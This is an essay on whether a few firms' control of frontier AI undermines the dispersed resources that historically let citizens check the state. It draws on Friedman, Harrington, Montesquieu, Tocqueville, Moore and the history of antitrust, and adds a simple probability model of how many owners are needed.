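# Concentrated control of frontier AI and the checks on the state: from dispersed property to AI models

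## What is concentrated, and which checks are at stake

A small number of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier AI. Political thinkers have argued since the seventeenth century that a free society needs economic resources to be spread among many independent owners, because people with their own resources can oppose a government without depending on it. The debate over concentrated control of frontier AI is about whether that argument applies to these companies. If everyone else comes to rely on a technology that a handful of firms control, citizens, associations and the press may lose some of their ability to restrain the state.

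In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1981, a reprint of an essay written around 1960), the economist Milton Friedman argued that competitive capitalism separates economic power from political power, so that each can offset the other. He also thought economic power was easier to spread, because someone can become a millionaire without making anyone else poorer, while a country has room for only one president. Frontier AI is a hard case for his second claim because the cost of entry keeps the number of owners small.

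### How firms make a frontier model

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of many simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next, and these numbers are called the model weights. Engineers set them by running an enormous number of examples through the network and using an algorithm that adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI requires) can run the model. Some developers publish the file, which makes theirs an open-weight model. Others keep it on their own servers and sell access over the internet, so customers can use the model only on the company's terms and for as long as the company allows.

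*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped prepare, describes AI development in stages. Developers first collect text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and harmful content. In pre-training, they run this data through a neural network for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model on narrower material and reward outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct. This takes less compute but a great deal of human labour. They then add components such as a chat window, web access and safety filters, release the product, and keep updating it. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

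Money alone is not enough to enter the field. The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* describes a feedback loop in which a company that knows more about its users can serve them better, which attracts more users, who supply more data. Skilled staff are also scarce. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski (2026) warns that if the best researchers can reach the frontier only by joining a few secretive laboratories, participation in the field will depend on the permission of a few individuals. The abundance of AI products can hide these barriers. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article, observes that new applications appear constantly while a small oligopoly controls the underlying technology.

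The barrier is lower for models a step behind the frontier. Developers can use distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation needs an existing teacher, it helps followers catch up but cannot by itself push the frontier forward. If a newspaper or a campaign group needs only a good model rather than the best one available, control of the frontier matters less than the cost figures suggest.

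### Civil society and democratic checks

Civil society is the organised life of a country outside the state: its associations, press, universities, unions, churches and campaign groups. A tenants' association that petitions the town council about damp flats is one example. The political scientist Larry Diamond (1997), in *Civil Society and the Development of Democracy*, requires such groups to be voluntary, self-started, at least partly self-funded and independent of the state. He excludes political parties, because they want to win office, and the profit-making business of firms, though he includes newspapers and publishers that earn money. The political theorist Jean Cohen (1998), in *Civil society*, includes families, which Diamond excludes.

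Philippe Schmitter's *Some Propositions about Civil Society and the Consolidation of Democracy* (1993) adds the condition of "dual autonomy", which requires civil society groups to be relatively independent of firms and families as well as public authorities. A union whose newsletter, membership records and legal research all run on one company's model may be entirely free of the government and still not meet this condition. Frontier AI firms themselves are not part of civil society under Schmitter's definition or Diamond's, even when they defy a government.

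Democratic checks are the ways elections, courts, legislatures and organised citizens restrain those who govern. *Constraining Governments* (Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova, 2020) sorts them by direction. Voters who remove a bad mayor exercise vertical accountability. A court that annuls the mayor's unlawful order exercises horizontal accountability, since it is another institution of the state. A local newspaper that reports that the mayor's brother won the road contract exercises diagonal accountability, the kind that media and civil society provide. The newspaper gives voters and judges information to act on but cannot punish anyone itself, which is why Lührmann and colleagues regard diagonal accountability as ultimately dependent on other institutions.

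Their measurements of 177 polities between 1900 and 2016 suggest that these checks are closely correlated. Diagonal accountability correlates with vertical accountability at 0.83 and with horizontal accountability at 0.82 (1 would be a perfect correlation), while vertical and horizontal accountability correlate with each other at 0.72. This fits the idea that the press and associations link voters to courts and parliaments. It does not establish that a free press causes honest elections, since a country may acquire both for some other reason.

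### The argument in six steps

The case for worrying about concentrated control of AI can be set out as five premises and a conclusion:

1. Free politics needs people who are able to oppose the state.
2. Those people need resources that the state does not control.
3. Dispersal supplies such resources.
4. Frontier AI is becoming a resource of this kind.
5. A few firms control frontier AI.
6. Therefore the democratic checks on the state weaken.

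The first premise is conceptual. Friedman counted the freedom to advocate radical changes in society as an essential element of political freedom, so a country in which nobody could do so would be unfree even if its constitution guaranteed that freedom. Whether opposition succeeds in practice is an empirical question. *What halts democratic erosion?* examines Benin, Ecuador and South Korea, where democracy eroded substantially in the years around 2010 without breaking down. It finds that accountability helped stop the decline in every case, through parliaments and courts, civil society and the media, or competition between and within parties. Because the study covers only countries where democracy survived, it can show how opposition worked but not how often it fails.

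The premises about independent resources and dispersal generalise from history. Friedman knew of no society with a large measure of political freedom that did not organise most economic activity through something like a private market. He also listed countries where private enterprise dominated but politics was not free, including Fascist Italy, Fascist Spain and Tsarist Russia. He therefore claimed that such an economy is necessary but not sufficient for political freedom.

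Dispersed property restrains the state in four ways. First, critics can earn a living without the state's permission. Friedman saw earning a living as the first difficulty for dissenters where the state pays everyone's wages. Second, an unpopular cause can find a backer among many owners of wealth. Friedman's *The Relation between Economic Freedom and Political Freedom* says it is enough to persuade a few of them. Third, owners and workers can withhold what the state needs to act. Fourth, rulers who need taxes, workers and soldiers must bargain with the people who supply them.

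Concentration affects these four checks differently. Private funding of dissent works because a campaigner turned away by one rich person can go to another, so it suffers directly when there are few owners. Refusal of cooperation may not weaken in the same way, because one company that holds something the government badly needs may be able to refuse more effectively than a thousand small suppliers, provided that its managers dare to. The state's dependence on revenue and labour could fail for a different reason. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the problem from a careers charity, suggests that if AI systems did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, governments would lose a selfish reason to look after their people, and strikes would lose their force.

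The fourth premise, that frontier AI is becoming a resource of this kind, is partly conceptual and partly empirical. Land feeds people and factories employ them, but a model drafts, translates, searches and calculates, so the premise needs an argument that access to such work protects a dissenter as a farm or a wage did. It also needs measurements of how far people have come to depend on AI. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) lists four features that could set AI apart from earlier automation: it takes over cognitive tasks, scales across the globe, serves general purposes and matters to national security. The last feature gives governments a motive to control AI firms that they do not have for firms such as bakeries.

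*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through direct software connections in 2025. A large share of use does not by itself show that these firms control frontier AI. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) locates many of the most consequential decisions inside private firms, which choose what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. It also cites American export controls on advanced chips as proof that some states can still cut off the compute that these firms' foreign rivals need. Firms may therefore control the models while a government controls part of the supply of compute needed for new ones.

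Someone could accept all five premises and still reject the conclusion. Even if dispersal supplies independent resources, other things may too, and some resources may not need to be dispersed. Opponents of a government may still have savings, meeting halls, printing presses and open-weight models, and these may be enough. The conclusion also depends on the claim that people cannot replace what they lose when frontier AI is in few hands. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly holds that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment from concentration should explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. It adds that wide access would not necessarily solve the problem, since governments may be unable to monitor dangerous capabilities once many people have them.

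Friedman saw private wealth as a counterweight to the state, and frontier AI firms are private. By his reasoning, a rich AI company could strengthen the restraint on government, at least while it remains independent. Whether it does depends on how much power the company and the government have over each other.

### Three worries about power

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats the People, the State and Enterprises as separate centres of power, and argues that some AI systems now form a fourth. The first three are enough to separate dangers that writers on AI often treat as one. The scheme groups universities and campaign organisations with whichever actor funds them and holds them to account. This is a bleaker view of civil society than Schmitter's, and a reminder that it can lose its independence to a company as well as to a ministry.

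Firms rule citizens when they make decisions that govern people's lives and give those people no say. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a study of human rights in the European Union, finds such power most troubling where people cannot understand a decision, negotiate its terms, change provider or obtain a review. A job applicant rejected by an automated system without explanation may face several of these obstacles at once. The study does not claim that large technology companies inevitably violate rights. The essay *The Enlightened Absolutists* criticizes Anthropic more sharply, arguing that the company writes, interprets and enforces its own principles, can rewrite them at will, and answers to no outside body if it departs from them. A firm could rule its users this way without having any interest in elections or government ministers.

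Firms capture government when they bend public decisions to their own interest. In *How Capitalism Became a Threat to Democracy*, the economist Mordecai Kurz (2024) describes how technological dominance can become lasting market power, because potential rivals find it better to cooperate with the leader than to compete, and how that market power can then concentrate political power. Capture can look like public protection, as when a safety licence that only three companies can afford shelters them from competition. The Civitas Institute, a Texas think tank, considers such a barrier no better for the public than one that firms build through market consolidation.

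Government capture of firms occurs when rulers use companies for their own political ends. A government that buys much of a firm's output, or decides whether it may import chips, can press it to drop a customer or hand over a critic's conversations. Having few firms makes this easier, because a ruler can summon five chief executives to one meeting instead of having to track down a thousand printers. This danger bears most directly on the six-step argument, because the state turns out to control a resource that seemed independent of it.

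A remedy for one of these dangers can make another worse. Suppose a parliament, alarmed at the influence of AI companies, lets a ministry inspect every new model and block its release. 80,000 Hours warns that such oversight might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for government officials. The ministry could, for example, delay a harmless model until the company stops serving an opposition newspaper.

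Some writers, such as Brad Littlejohn, would accept that risk. In *The Rise of Techno-feudalism*, he uses the civil wars of fifteenth-century England to argue that peace requires one clearly supreme power, able to hold all lesser powers in check. He sees a state too weak to control its largest companies as the greater danger. Friedman instead wanted to eliminate concentrated power where possible and disperse it where it could not be eliminated.

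## 1656 to 1966: dispersed property as a restraint on the state

Friedman wrote about wages, magazines and broadcasting time. English and French writers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries made a similar case about land, noble privileges and self-governing towns. They agreed that people with resources of their own can restrain a ruler, but disagreed about how many such people a free country needs. Some relied on thousands of small owners, and others on a few great ones who were each strong enough to refuse a king.

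### Land, bread and armies

James Harrington's *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656) described an imaginary republic closely modelled on England, which had executed its king seven years before. Harrington argued that people who lack bread become the servants of whoever supplies it, so a man who feeds a whole people rules them. In a farming country the landowners supply the bread, and he concluded that the form of government follows the "balance" of land. Where one man owns about three quarters of it, as he believed the Ottoman sultan did, the result is absolute monarchy. Where a nobility holds that share, alone or with the clergy, the king has to govern alongside it. A republic is possible where no person or small group owns enough land to outweigh everyone else.

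Force can hold up a government that does not fit the balance of property, but Harrington expected such governments to be short-lived. He thought a roughly even split of land between nobles and people was worse, because the conflict between them would last until one side had taken the other's share.

Harrington was arguing against the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who had said that agreements between a ruler and a people are mere words unless a sword enforces them. Harrington replied that the sword needs soldiers to hold it, and soldiers need food from somebody's land. A king who owns that land can ignore his promises, but he has to keep them if the nobles own it and their tenants serve as the soldiers.

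This is the original form of the check that comes from a state's dependence on revenue and labour. It can work without brave dissenters, since owners who care only about their rents will still demand something in return. It fails when a ruler finds another way to pay and feed soldiers, which is why political scientists later studied states funded by oil. Harrington's premise about bread also implies another check, independent livelihood, because a farmer who grows his own food has less to fear from a master.

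Harrington did not expect land to stay dispersed by itself. His republic had an "agrarian" law that limited large estates to land worth £2,000 a year, so the state had to maintain the dispersed ownership that restrained it. He did not rely on property alone, since the republic also had a secret ballot and rotation in office, according to the National Constitution Center. The Center reports that *Oceana* was the only one of his works that Americans read widely.

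Harrington's own life shows how little private means can do against a government that ignores the courts. After the monarchy returned, Charles II's officials held him in the Tower of London for five months without trial. When he obtained a court order for a hearing, they shipped him to an island off Plymouth. According to the introduction to his book, a bribe protected him from daily brutality in the Tower, and a £5,000 bond from his family got him moved from the island to a prison in the town, but neither got him a trial.

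Harrington doubted that money could support political power as land did, because land has a root while money is "upon the wing". He made an exception for trading places with little land, such as Holland and Genoa. The French political writer Montesquieu saw an advantage in money's mobility. Céline Spector, a scholar of his work, points to his account of the bill of exchange, a written order to pay that let merchants move wealth between countries without carrying coin. Persecuted Jews used it to keep their wealth from violent rulers, which gave princes a selfish reason for restraint. By this reasoning, a data centre resembles Harrington's land because a government can seize it where it stands, while a file of model weights is closer to a bill of exchange because it can be moved abroad.

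### Nobles, factions and associations

In *The Spirit of Laws* (1748), Montesquieu described a different check, "intermediate" powers, by which he meant a nobility, a clergy and towns with privileges of their own. He argued that monarchy, which he defined as one person governing by fixed laws, needs these powers. He warned that if they were abolished, the country would soon become either a popular state or a despotism, where one person's whims decide everything. He compared the intermediate powers to the weeds and pebbles that stop the ocean at the shore.

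A king's order has to pass through lords, bishops and magistrates before it reaches a village, and any of them can check his power by delaying the order, pleading against it or refusing to carry it out. They don't have to be admirable to serve as a check. Montesquieu thought the clergy's power was dangerous in a republic, but saw it as the only barrier to arbitrary rule in Spain and Portugal. He considered nobles too ignorant and lazy to safeguard the law, so he wanted permanent courts to do it. He had an interest in the matter, having inherited both a barony and a senior judge's post in Bordeaux, according to the biographical note in Touro Pressbooks' *Charles Louis de Secondat, Baron de Montesquieu (1689-1755)*.

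Montesquieu's intermediate powers were few and large, and he called them "dependent" because the prince was the source of all authority. They could restrain the prince only because he also depended on them to get things done. Montesquieu was much more suspicious of great private power in a republic, where he thought the kind of magnate who protects a king's subjects could threaten his fellow citizens. He argued that a citizen who acquires exorbitant power in a republic can abuse it more freely than a monarch can, because a republic's laws, unlike a monarchy's, are not designed with a powerful individual in mind.

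The United States had no nobility to rely on. In *The Federalist 10* (1787), one of a series of newspaper essays urging New Yorkers to accept the proposed constitution, James Madison worried about factions, which he defined as groups whose shared passion or interest sets them against other people's rights or the common good. He thought their most common cause was the unequal distribution of property, which divides creditors from debtors and landowners from manufacturers. Ordinary voting can defeat a minority faction, but a majority faction is harder to stop. Madison's remedy was a large country, which contains more interests, so fewer citizens share any one motive to oppress the rest, and those who do have trouble finding each other and acting together. He added that when their purpose is dishonourable, distrust grows with the number of people who have to agree.

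This argument does not fit any of the four ways in which dispersed property restrains the state, because it is about protecting citizens from one another. It also does not call for equal property. Madison listed an equal division of property among the "improper or wicked" projects that a large republic would help to defeat, so he would probably not have welcomed Harrington's agrarian law.

In *The Federalist 51* (1788), Madison turned to the danger from rulers and relied on an independent livelihood for officials. If the legislature controls the pay of judges or the president, he argued, their independence in every other respect is nominal. He also considered protecting minorities through an authority independent of society, such as a hereditary ruler, but found this protection precarious because the authority might side with an unjust majority or turn against both the majority and the minority.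 The same doubt applies to the hope that a powerful company will defend citizens against their government, since nothing obliges the company to take the citizens' side.

Madison's large republic hinders honest cooperation too. Ten thousand people who want to withhold an unjust tax have to find each other and act at the same time. Half a century later, Alexis de Tocqueville described in *Democracy in America* how Americans managed it. He observed that in an aristocracy, every great lord already heads an association of his dependants, and a few lords can combine easily because each brings so much strength. Citizens of a democracy are independent of one another but individually weak, so their associations need many members to have any power, which makes them harder to form. Tocqueville wanted voluntary associations to replace the powerful individuals whom equality had removed.

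Tocqueville's best example is a temperance pledge. When he first heard that 100,000 Americans had publicly promised to give up spirits, he took it for a joke and wondered why they did not just drink water at home. He came to see that together they were acting like a nobleman who dresses plainly to discourage luxury. In France, he guessed, each of the 100,000 would have written separately to the government asking it to watch the public houses. The pledge was not directed against the state, but strikes and boycotts also work by joint abstention, so the example shows how large numbers of weak people can refuse to cooperate.

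Tocqueville thought citizens needed newspapers to form associations. A newspaper, he argued, reaches people who hold the same view without knowing of each other, then keeps them in touch when they are too poor or too busy to meet. It survives only if enough readers share its principles. Many small payments can thus fund dissent privately, without rich patrons. Tocqueville also feared that if government took over the work of associations, citizens would lose the habit of combining and then need government to do still more.

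### Employers, patrons and anonymous buyers

By the twentieth century most people in industrial countries lived on wages. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek adapted the argument to them. He wrote that private property protects even those who own none, because nobody has complete power over any individual when many people acting independently control the means of production. One chapter opens with the revolutionary Leon Trotsky's remark that where the state is the only employer, opposition means slow starvation. Hayek thus relied mainly on independent livelihood, which Harrington's farmer got from his own land and Hayek's worker gets from being able to change employers. His 1945 essay on knowledge gives a separate reason for dispersal, that no planner can gather what scattered individuals know.

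In an essay on the history and principles of liberalism, Friedman credits Hayek, Ludwig von Mises and Henry Simons with the idea that economic freedom is a means to political freedom. In his examples, Americans who lost government jobs because they were communists, or were accused of it, could look for private work. If one of them took up farming, the buyers of his wheat would not know whether a communist or a fascist had grown it. The publisher of a radical magazine could raise money from a few rich sympathisers or sell copies to many readers. Even investors who detested the magazine would fund it if it looked likely to make a profit, and the merchant who supplied its paper would not know which magazine the paper was for.

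These examples rely on independent livelihoods and private funding of dissent, but several also depend on anonymity. The wheat farmer is safe because his customers cannot find out his opinions. A company that sells access to an AI model through customer accounts can know who is buying, so a dissenter who relies on it loses that protection and has only the chance of finding a different seller.

Friedman assumed that a firm would usually have competitors. He thought there were few natural monopolies, industries in which one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than several. He considered regulation, state ownership and private monopoly all bad answers to them. Frontier AI, with its high cost of entry, looks closer to a natural monopoly than to the competitive industries he considered normal.

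He also reported a case of the reverse, in which political freedom limited economic control. After the Second World War, the British government had legal powers to direct workers to particular jobs. It seldom used them and let them lapse, because compulsory allocation conflicted with civil rights that the British valued. Friedman noted that the writers who predicted a slide into "serfdom" might still prove right, but that such conflicts had so far mostly ended with the collectivist policy giving way.

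### Churchill and the Hollywood blacklist

In the first chapter of *Capitalism and Freedom*, Friedman wrote that between 1933 and the outbreak of war, Winston Churchill, then a member of parliament and a former minister, could not speak on British radio about the danger from Nazi Germany because the BBC was a government monopoly and considered him too controversial. Essential Scholars (2022), an introductory series on economic and political thinkers, retells the story and concludes that where economic power is dispersed, there is "always someone else to appeal to".

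The ban was less complete than Friedman claimed. Churchill broadcast on the causes of war in November 1934 and on India the following January, though the BBC did keep him off the air for much of the decade. The newspapers support Friedman's point better than the radio does. Churchill had no other broadcaster to turn to, but when the *Evening Standard* dropped his column in 1938 over his views on foreign policy, the *Daily Telegraph* took it on.

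The other case is the Hollywood blacklist. From 1947 the film studios refused to employ people suspected of communist sympathies, among them some 150 writers. Friedman took his account from a *Time* magazine article of January 1959. Two years earlier the Academy Award for best story had gone to "Robert Rich", a pseudonym of the blacklisted screenwriter Dalton Trumbo. The producer, Frank King, explained that he owed it to his stockholders to buy the best script he could. The article reported that blacklisted writers were producing at least 15 per cent of current Hollywood films. Friedman condemned the blacklist as a collusive arrangement that destroyed freedom, and argued that it failed because the profit motive made it expensive to maintain.

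The case supports him less than he thought. There were several private studios, yet under political pressure they all made the same choice, and the formal ban lasted more than a decade. The market did save some livelihoods, but only for people who could work under a false name, which ruled out film actors. Trumbo, a screenwriter, could earn money as long as nobody knew that the words were his, which is a poor substitute for being able to speak in public.

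### How the number of owners matters

A simple calculation shows why the number of owners affects the checks differently. The figures are invented for illustration. Suppose a dissenter approaches *n* wealthy owners, who decide independently, and each has a chance *q* of backing her. All of them turn her away with a chance of (1 − *q*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one says yes is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

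If each owner backs her one time in twenty (*q* = 0.05), she finds support 14 per cent of the time with three owners and 99 per cent of the time with 100, even though each owner is no more likely to back her. She needs 14 owners for a better than even chance of support.

Now suppose that the government wants something, such as a surveillance system, and that *n* companies could supply it. Each refuses with a chance *p*, again independently. The government goes without only if all of them refuse, which happens with a chance of

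*p*^*n*.

If *p* = 0.5, a single supplier blocks the project half the time. Three suppliers block it 12.5 per cent of the time and ten only 0.1 per cent of the time, because one willing company is enough. Dispersal therefore strengthens private funding of dissent but weakens refusal to cooperate. Friedman could trust thousands of patrons and Montesquieu a few great lords without either being wrong, because they had different checks in mind.

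The second formula assumes that the companies can replace one another. If ten companies each made a part that nobody else could make, any one of them could stop the project, and the chance of at least one refusal would be 99.9 per cent. General strikes work in a similar way, since a government may be able to replace some railway workers or electricians but not all of them. Dispersed owners and workers can also refuse effectively if they organise to act together, as Tocqueville's temperance campaigners did.

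Neither formula directly covers the other two checks. The funding calculation applies to independent livelihood if *q* is the chance that an employer hires a known critic, but a critic needs the job every month, while a campaign may need only one large gift. For dependence on revenue and labour, whether the ruler can do without the suppliers altogether matters more than how many there are.

### When owners choose alike

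Both formulas assume that the owners decide independently, but in reality they read the same newspapers, belong to the same clubs and fear the same ministers. Suppose that half the time all the owners copy a single decision, and the other half they decide for themselves. Each owner's chance of saying yes is unchanged.

| Number of owners | Dissenter finds a backer, independent owners | Dissenter finds a backer, owners copy half the time | All suppliers refuse, independent owners | All suppliers refuse, owners copy half the time |
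|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 14% | 10% | 12.5% | 31% |
| 10 | 40% | 23% | 0.1% | 25% |
| 100 | 99% | 52% | almost 0% | 25% |

With 100 owners, the dissenter's chance falls from near certainty to about even, and adding more owners cannot raise it above 52.5 per cent. If the owners always copied one another, 100 of them would give her no better chance than one. The same conformity makes refusing to cooperate more effective, because suppliers who act alike can all refuse at once.

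That benefit depends on why the companies act alike. Companies that share a professional code may all refuse an unlawful order. If they instead share a fear of losing an export licence, each becomes less likely to refuse the order or to fund a critic, so both checks weaken. A vague threat can have the same effect. Tocqueville observed that when a government bans some associations and permits others, people who cannot tell in advance which are banned avoid them all.

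*Social democracy and freedom* (2020), an essay on Steve Randy Waldman's blog Interfluidity, objects to Friedman mainly over the lack of independence. Waldman agrees that political freedom depends on economic structure, but he thinks dissenters were protected by a wide distribution of wealth, "largely uncorrelated with political commitments", rather than by capitalism itself. When *Capitalism and Freedom* appeared in 1962, many economists believed that extreme inequality corrected itself as countries grew rich, so Friedman could expect a large and varied supply of patrons. Inequality has since risen and industries have consolidated.

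Waldman adds that inequality makes speaking out riskier. In 1962 someone who lost a good job over an opinion might have dropped from the upper middle of the income scale to somewhat below the middle, which was bearable. In a more unequal country they would lose more, so people with comfortable positions have more reason to keep quiet. This damages independent livelihood even if the number of employers stays the same. His remedy combines limits on the size of firms with generous benefits for everyone. Hayek might have objected that such benefits make people dependent on the state, but Waldman answers that they are universal, so no official decides whether a particular critic deserves them.

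One commenter on the essay thought it blamed economics for a cultural problem. He imagined two countries with identical employment laws. In one, people believe that reasonable citizens may differ about religion. In the other, they think heretics deserve to lose their jobs, and ambitious employees look for signs of heresy in their rivals. He concluded that inequality makes life in the second country nastier but isn't its main problem. In the calculation's terms, the second country may have thousands of employers, but a shared belief has brought every employer's *q* close to zero.

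Friedman's defenders can reply that a dissenter does not need many patrons if the few she can approach disagree with one another. Karl Marx lived for years largely on money from one man, Friedrich Engels, whose family part-owned a cotton mill. Suppose there are three patrons, each willing to back a third of all causes. If their tastes are identical, a third of causes find support. If their choices are independent, the figure is 70 per cent, and if no two back the same cause, every cause has a backer. Disagreement among patrons can therefore make up for their small number, but only if each is willing to back a large share of causes. Three patrons who each back 5 per cent of causes can support at most 15 per cent, however much they disagree.

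The reply is weakest where the owners have a common interest. Three billionaires may disagree about religion, immigration and foreign policy, so a dissenter on any of these may find a supporter among them. But all three are likely to refuse to support a campaign to tax billionaires or break up their companies. Waldman likewise expects the winners in an economic system to fund mostly views that sustain it, though he allows for the occasional rich eccentric.

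### Whose side the owners take

The American sociologist Barrington Moore asked when property owners had in fact restrained the state. His *Social Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (1966) compares how England, France, the United States, Germany, Japan, Russia, China and India entered the modern world. Its best-known conclusion is that there is no democracy without a bourgeoisie, a class of merchants, manufacturers and professionals with an economic base of its own. Such a class earns its living independently of the state, while the state depends on it for revenue and labour, and a crown that needs its money has to listen to it.

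Moore argued that whether a bourgeoisie produced democracy depended partly on its allies. In England, many landowners produced wool and grain for the market, which gave them interests in common with town merchants and made them less dependent on royal favour. Together the two groups curbed the power of the crown. Late nineteenth-century Germany also had wealthy industrialists and plenty of private property, but its largest owners had more to gain from supporting the state than from opposing it. The industrialists allied themselves with the Prussian landlords and the monarchy, and in return received tariffs, government orders and protection against the labour movement.

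Eight countries are too few to establish a general law, and later researchers questioned whether Moore had picked the right class. In *Capitalist Development and Democracy* (1992), Dietrich Rueschemeyer, Evelyne Huber Stephens and John Stephens compared a larger set of countries in Europe and the Americas. They found that the urban working class had pressed most consistently for the vote. The bourgeoisie had often supported parliaments that represented it, but then resisted extending the vote to its workers.

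## 1890 to 2024: large firms as a danger to democracy

Moore's German industrialists strengthened a state they might have restrained, while many Americans of the same period feared that their largest companies would take over the state. By the 1880s John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil refined most of the country's oil. It was organised as a trust, in which the owners of competing companies hand their shares to a single board. Similar trusts soon followed in sugar and whiskey. Farmers and small refiners complained about prices, railway rates and legislators who seemed to work for the trusts.

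### From the Sherman Act to Brandeis

In 1890 Senator John Sherman of Ohio told his colleagues that a nation unwilling to endure a king in politics should not endure one over the production and sale of the necessaries of life. He also made a tactical argument, quoted by the law professor Robert Pitofsky (1979) in *The Political Content of Antitrust*, that Congress must heed the voters or "be ready for the socialist, the communist, and the nihilist". The Sherman Act of 1890 outlawed agreements in restraint of trade and attempts to monopolise. It is the foundation of American competition law, known as antitrust.

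Scholars disagree about how much politics mattered to the Act's supporters. *Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2025), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, calls politics the founders' core concern. *Testing Political Antitrust* (McCarty and Shahshahani, 2023) calls it one of many considerations. In *The Problem of Bigness* (2019), the economic historian Naomi Lamoreaux argues that Americans have always feared the political dangers of large firms as well as their prices. She also argues that policymakers struggled to guard against those dangers without punishing companies that grew by innovating.

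The Act did little at first. In 1895 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a company that controlled almost all American sugar refining, because it held that manufacturing was not commerce. Between 1895 and 1904, according to Kurz's essay in Project Syndicate, more than 2,000 firms merged into 157 conglomerates. Later courts enforced the law more strictly, but they judged how a firm had become dominant rather than how large it was. In a 1945 case against the aluminium producer Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand suggested that Congress had preferred many small producers to a system in which most people must accept the discretion of a few. He still accepted that a company breaks no law if it wins its whole market through superior skill. A firm whose AI models are better than its rivals' could use the same defence.

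Louis Brandeis, a Boston lawyer who joined the Supreme Court in 1916, gave the fullest early account of the political danger. His *Other People's Money* (1914) described how a few investment bankers used the public's deposits to control railways and manufacturers, by sitting on their boards and deciding who could borrow. In 1915 he told a federal commission that the main objection to the very large corporation was "industrial absolutism". A steelworker could not bargain with United States Steel on anything like equal terms, and Brandeis doubted that people who obeyed all day at work could govern themselves as citizens. He was worried about independent livelihood, the check that Hayek later expected a choice of employers to protect, and he saw that a private employer could be large enough to take away most of that choice.

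### German cartels and the Nazi regime

In the 1930s, critics of large firms gained a more frightening example in Germany, where industry relied heavily on cartels, agreements in which separate firms fix prices or divide up markets. President Franklin Roosevelt told Congress in 1938 that fascism was, in essence, private power growing stronger than the democratic state. Senator Harley Kilgore, who chaired wartime hearings on cartels, said their money and influence had made the Nazi seizure of power possible.

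*De-Nazifying by De-Cartelizing*, by the law professor Daniel Crane (2023), describes how American officials acted on this belief in occupied Germany. From December 1945 the occupation government had a Decartelization Branch, with 94 lawyers and investigators at its peak. Its staff wanted to teach Germans that "political democracy cannot long survive the disappearance of economic democracy". The branch was largely responsible for breaking up the chemical combine IG Farben and listed about 70 further targets, but achieved little else before it closed in 1949. General Lucius Clay, the military governor, wanted German industry to recover quickly and repeatedly sided with the businessmen on his staff. Crane finds this unsurprising, because a military government is itself centralised and hierarchical.

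The project had more effect in the United States, where its findings influenced a 1950 law that tightened controls on mergers. In Pitofsky's reading, the debates on that law show a clear fear in Congress that an economy dominated by a few giant corporations could make it easier to overthrow democratic institutions during domestic disorder.

Scholars disagree about whether economic concentration helped bring Hitler to power. The legal scholar Tim Wu has argued that extreme concentration creates conditions ripe for dictatorship, while accepting that the Depression, antisemitism and weak institutions also contributed. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, discusses a reply by the economist Tyler Cowen, who objected that the history of IG Farben, on which Wu relied, shows that the company profited from Nazi rule, not that it caused it. The timing of corporate support favours Cowen's view.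 Most large German firms had supported other parties, and IG Farben made its best-known donation on 27 February 1933, four weeks after Hitler became chancellor. Swedish industry was also highly concentrated, with much of it under the influence of one family, the Wallenbergs, yet Sweden remained a democracy.

In *Fascism and Monopoly*, Crane (2020) puts more weight on what happened after 1933. He describes a "Faustian bargain" in which the regime gave firms monopoly profits in return for their support. The cartels became a means of control because the government could now compel firms to join them. He also cites the US War Department's view that the Nazis would have been "helpless" without the firms' bureaucratic structure. If that is right, the large firms had the power to refuse cooperation and did not use it. The German case is therefore better evidence that a dictatorship can use concentrated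 industry than that such industry produces dictatorship.

### Galbraith, Lindblom and Pitofsky

Some post-war economists thought other large organisations could restrain large firms. In *American Capitalism* (1952), John Kenneth Galbraith called this "countervailing power". A grocery chain that buys for thousands of shops can force a big food manufacturer to lower its prices, and a union can force a large employer to raise wages. Galbraith wanted governments to help the weaker side organise instead of breaking up the stronger one. His critic George Stigler objected that the two sides might share the profits at everyone else's expense. Countervailing power also does not protect people who belong to no large organisation. A ministry or a bank may be able to bargain with an AI company, but a tenants' association probably cannot.

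Charles Lindblom's *Politics and Markets* (1977) described how businesses can influence government without lobbying. In a market economy, private managers decide whether to build factories and hire workers. A government cannot order them to do so, but voters punish it when jobs disappear, so officials try to keep businesses confident. Lindblom called this the "privileged position" of business. A thousand small firms that each postpone an investment can cause a recession just as five large ones can, so this power does not depend on concentration. But a large firm can also make the threat explicit and bargain over it, which a thousand small firms would find hard.

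Pitofsky, whom the government appointed to the Federal Trade Commission soon after he wrote, tried to bring such concerns back into the law. Economists of the Chicago School had persuaded the courts to ask mainly whether a merger or business practice was efficient. Pitofsky agreed that efficiency should come first but named three political concerns that should count as well:

1. Concentrated economic power will breed antidemocratic political pressure.
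2. A few private decision-makers will control the welfare of everyone else.
3. An economy dominated by a few giants will make it impossible for the state not to intervene more.

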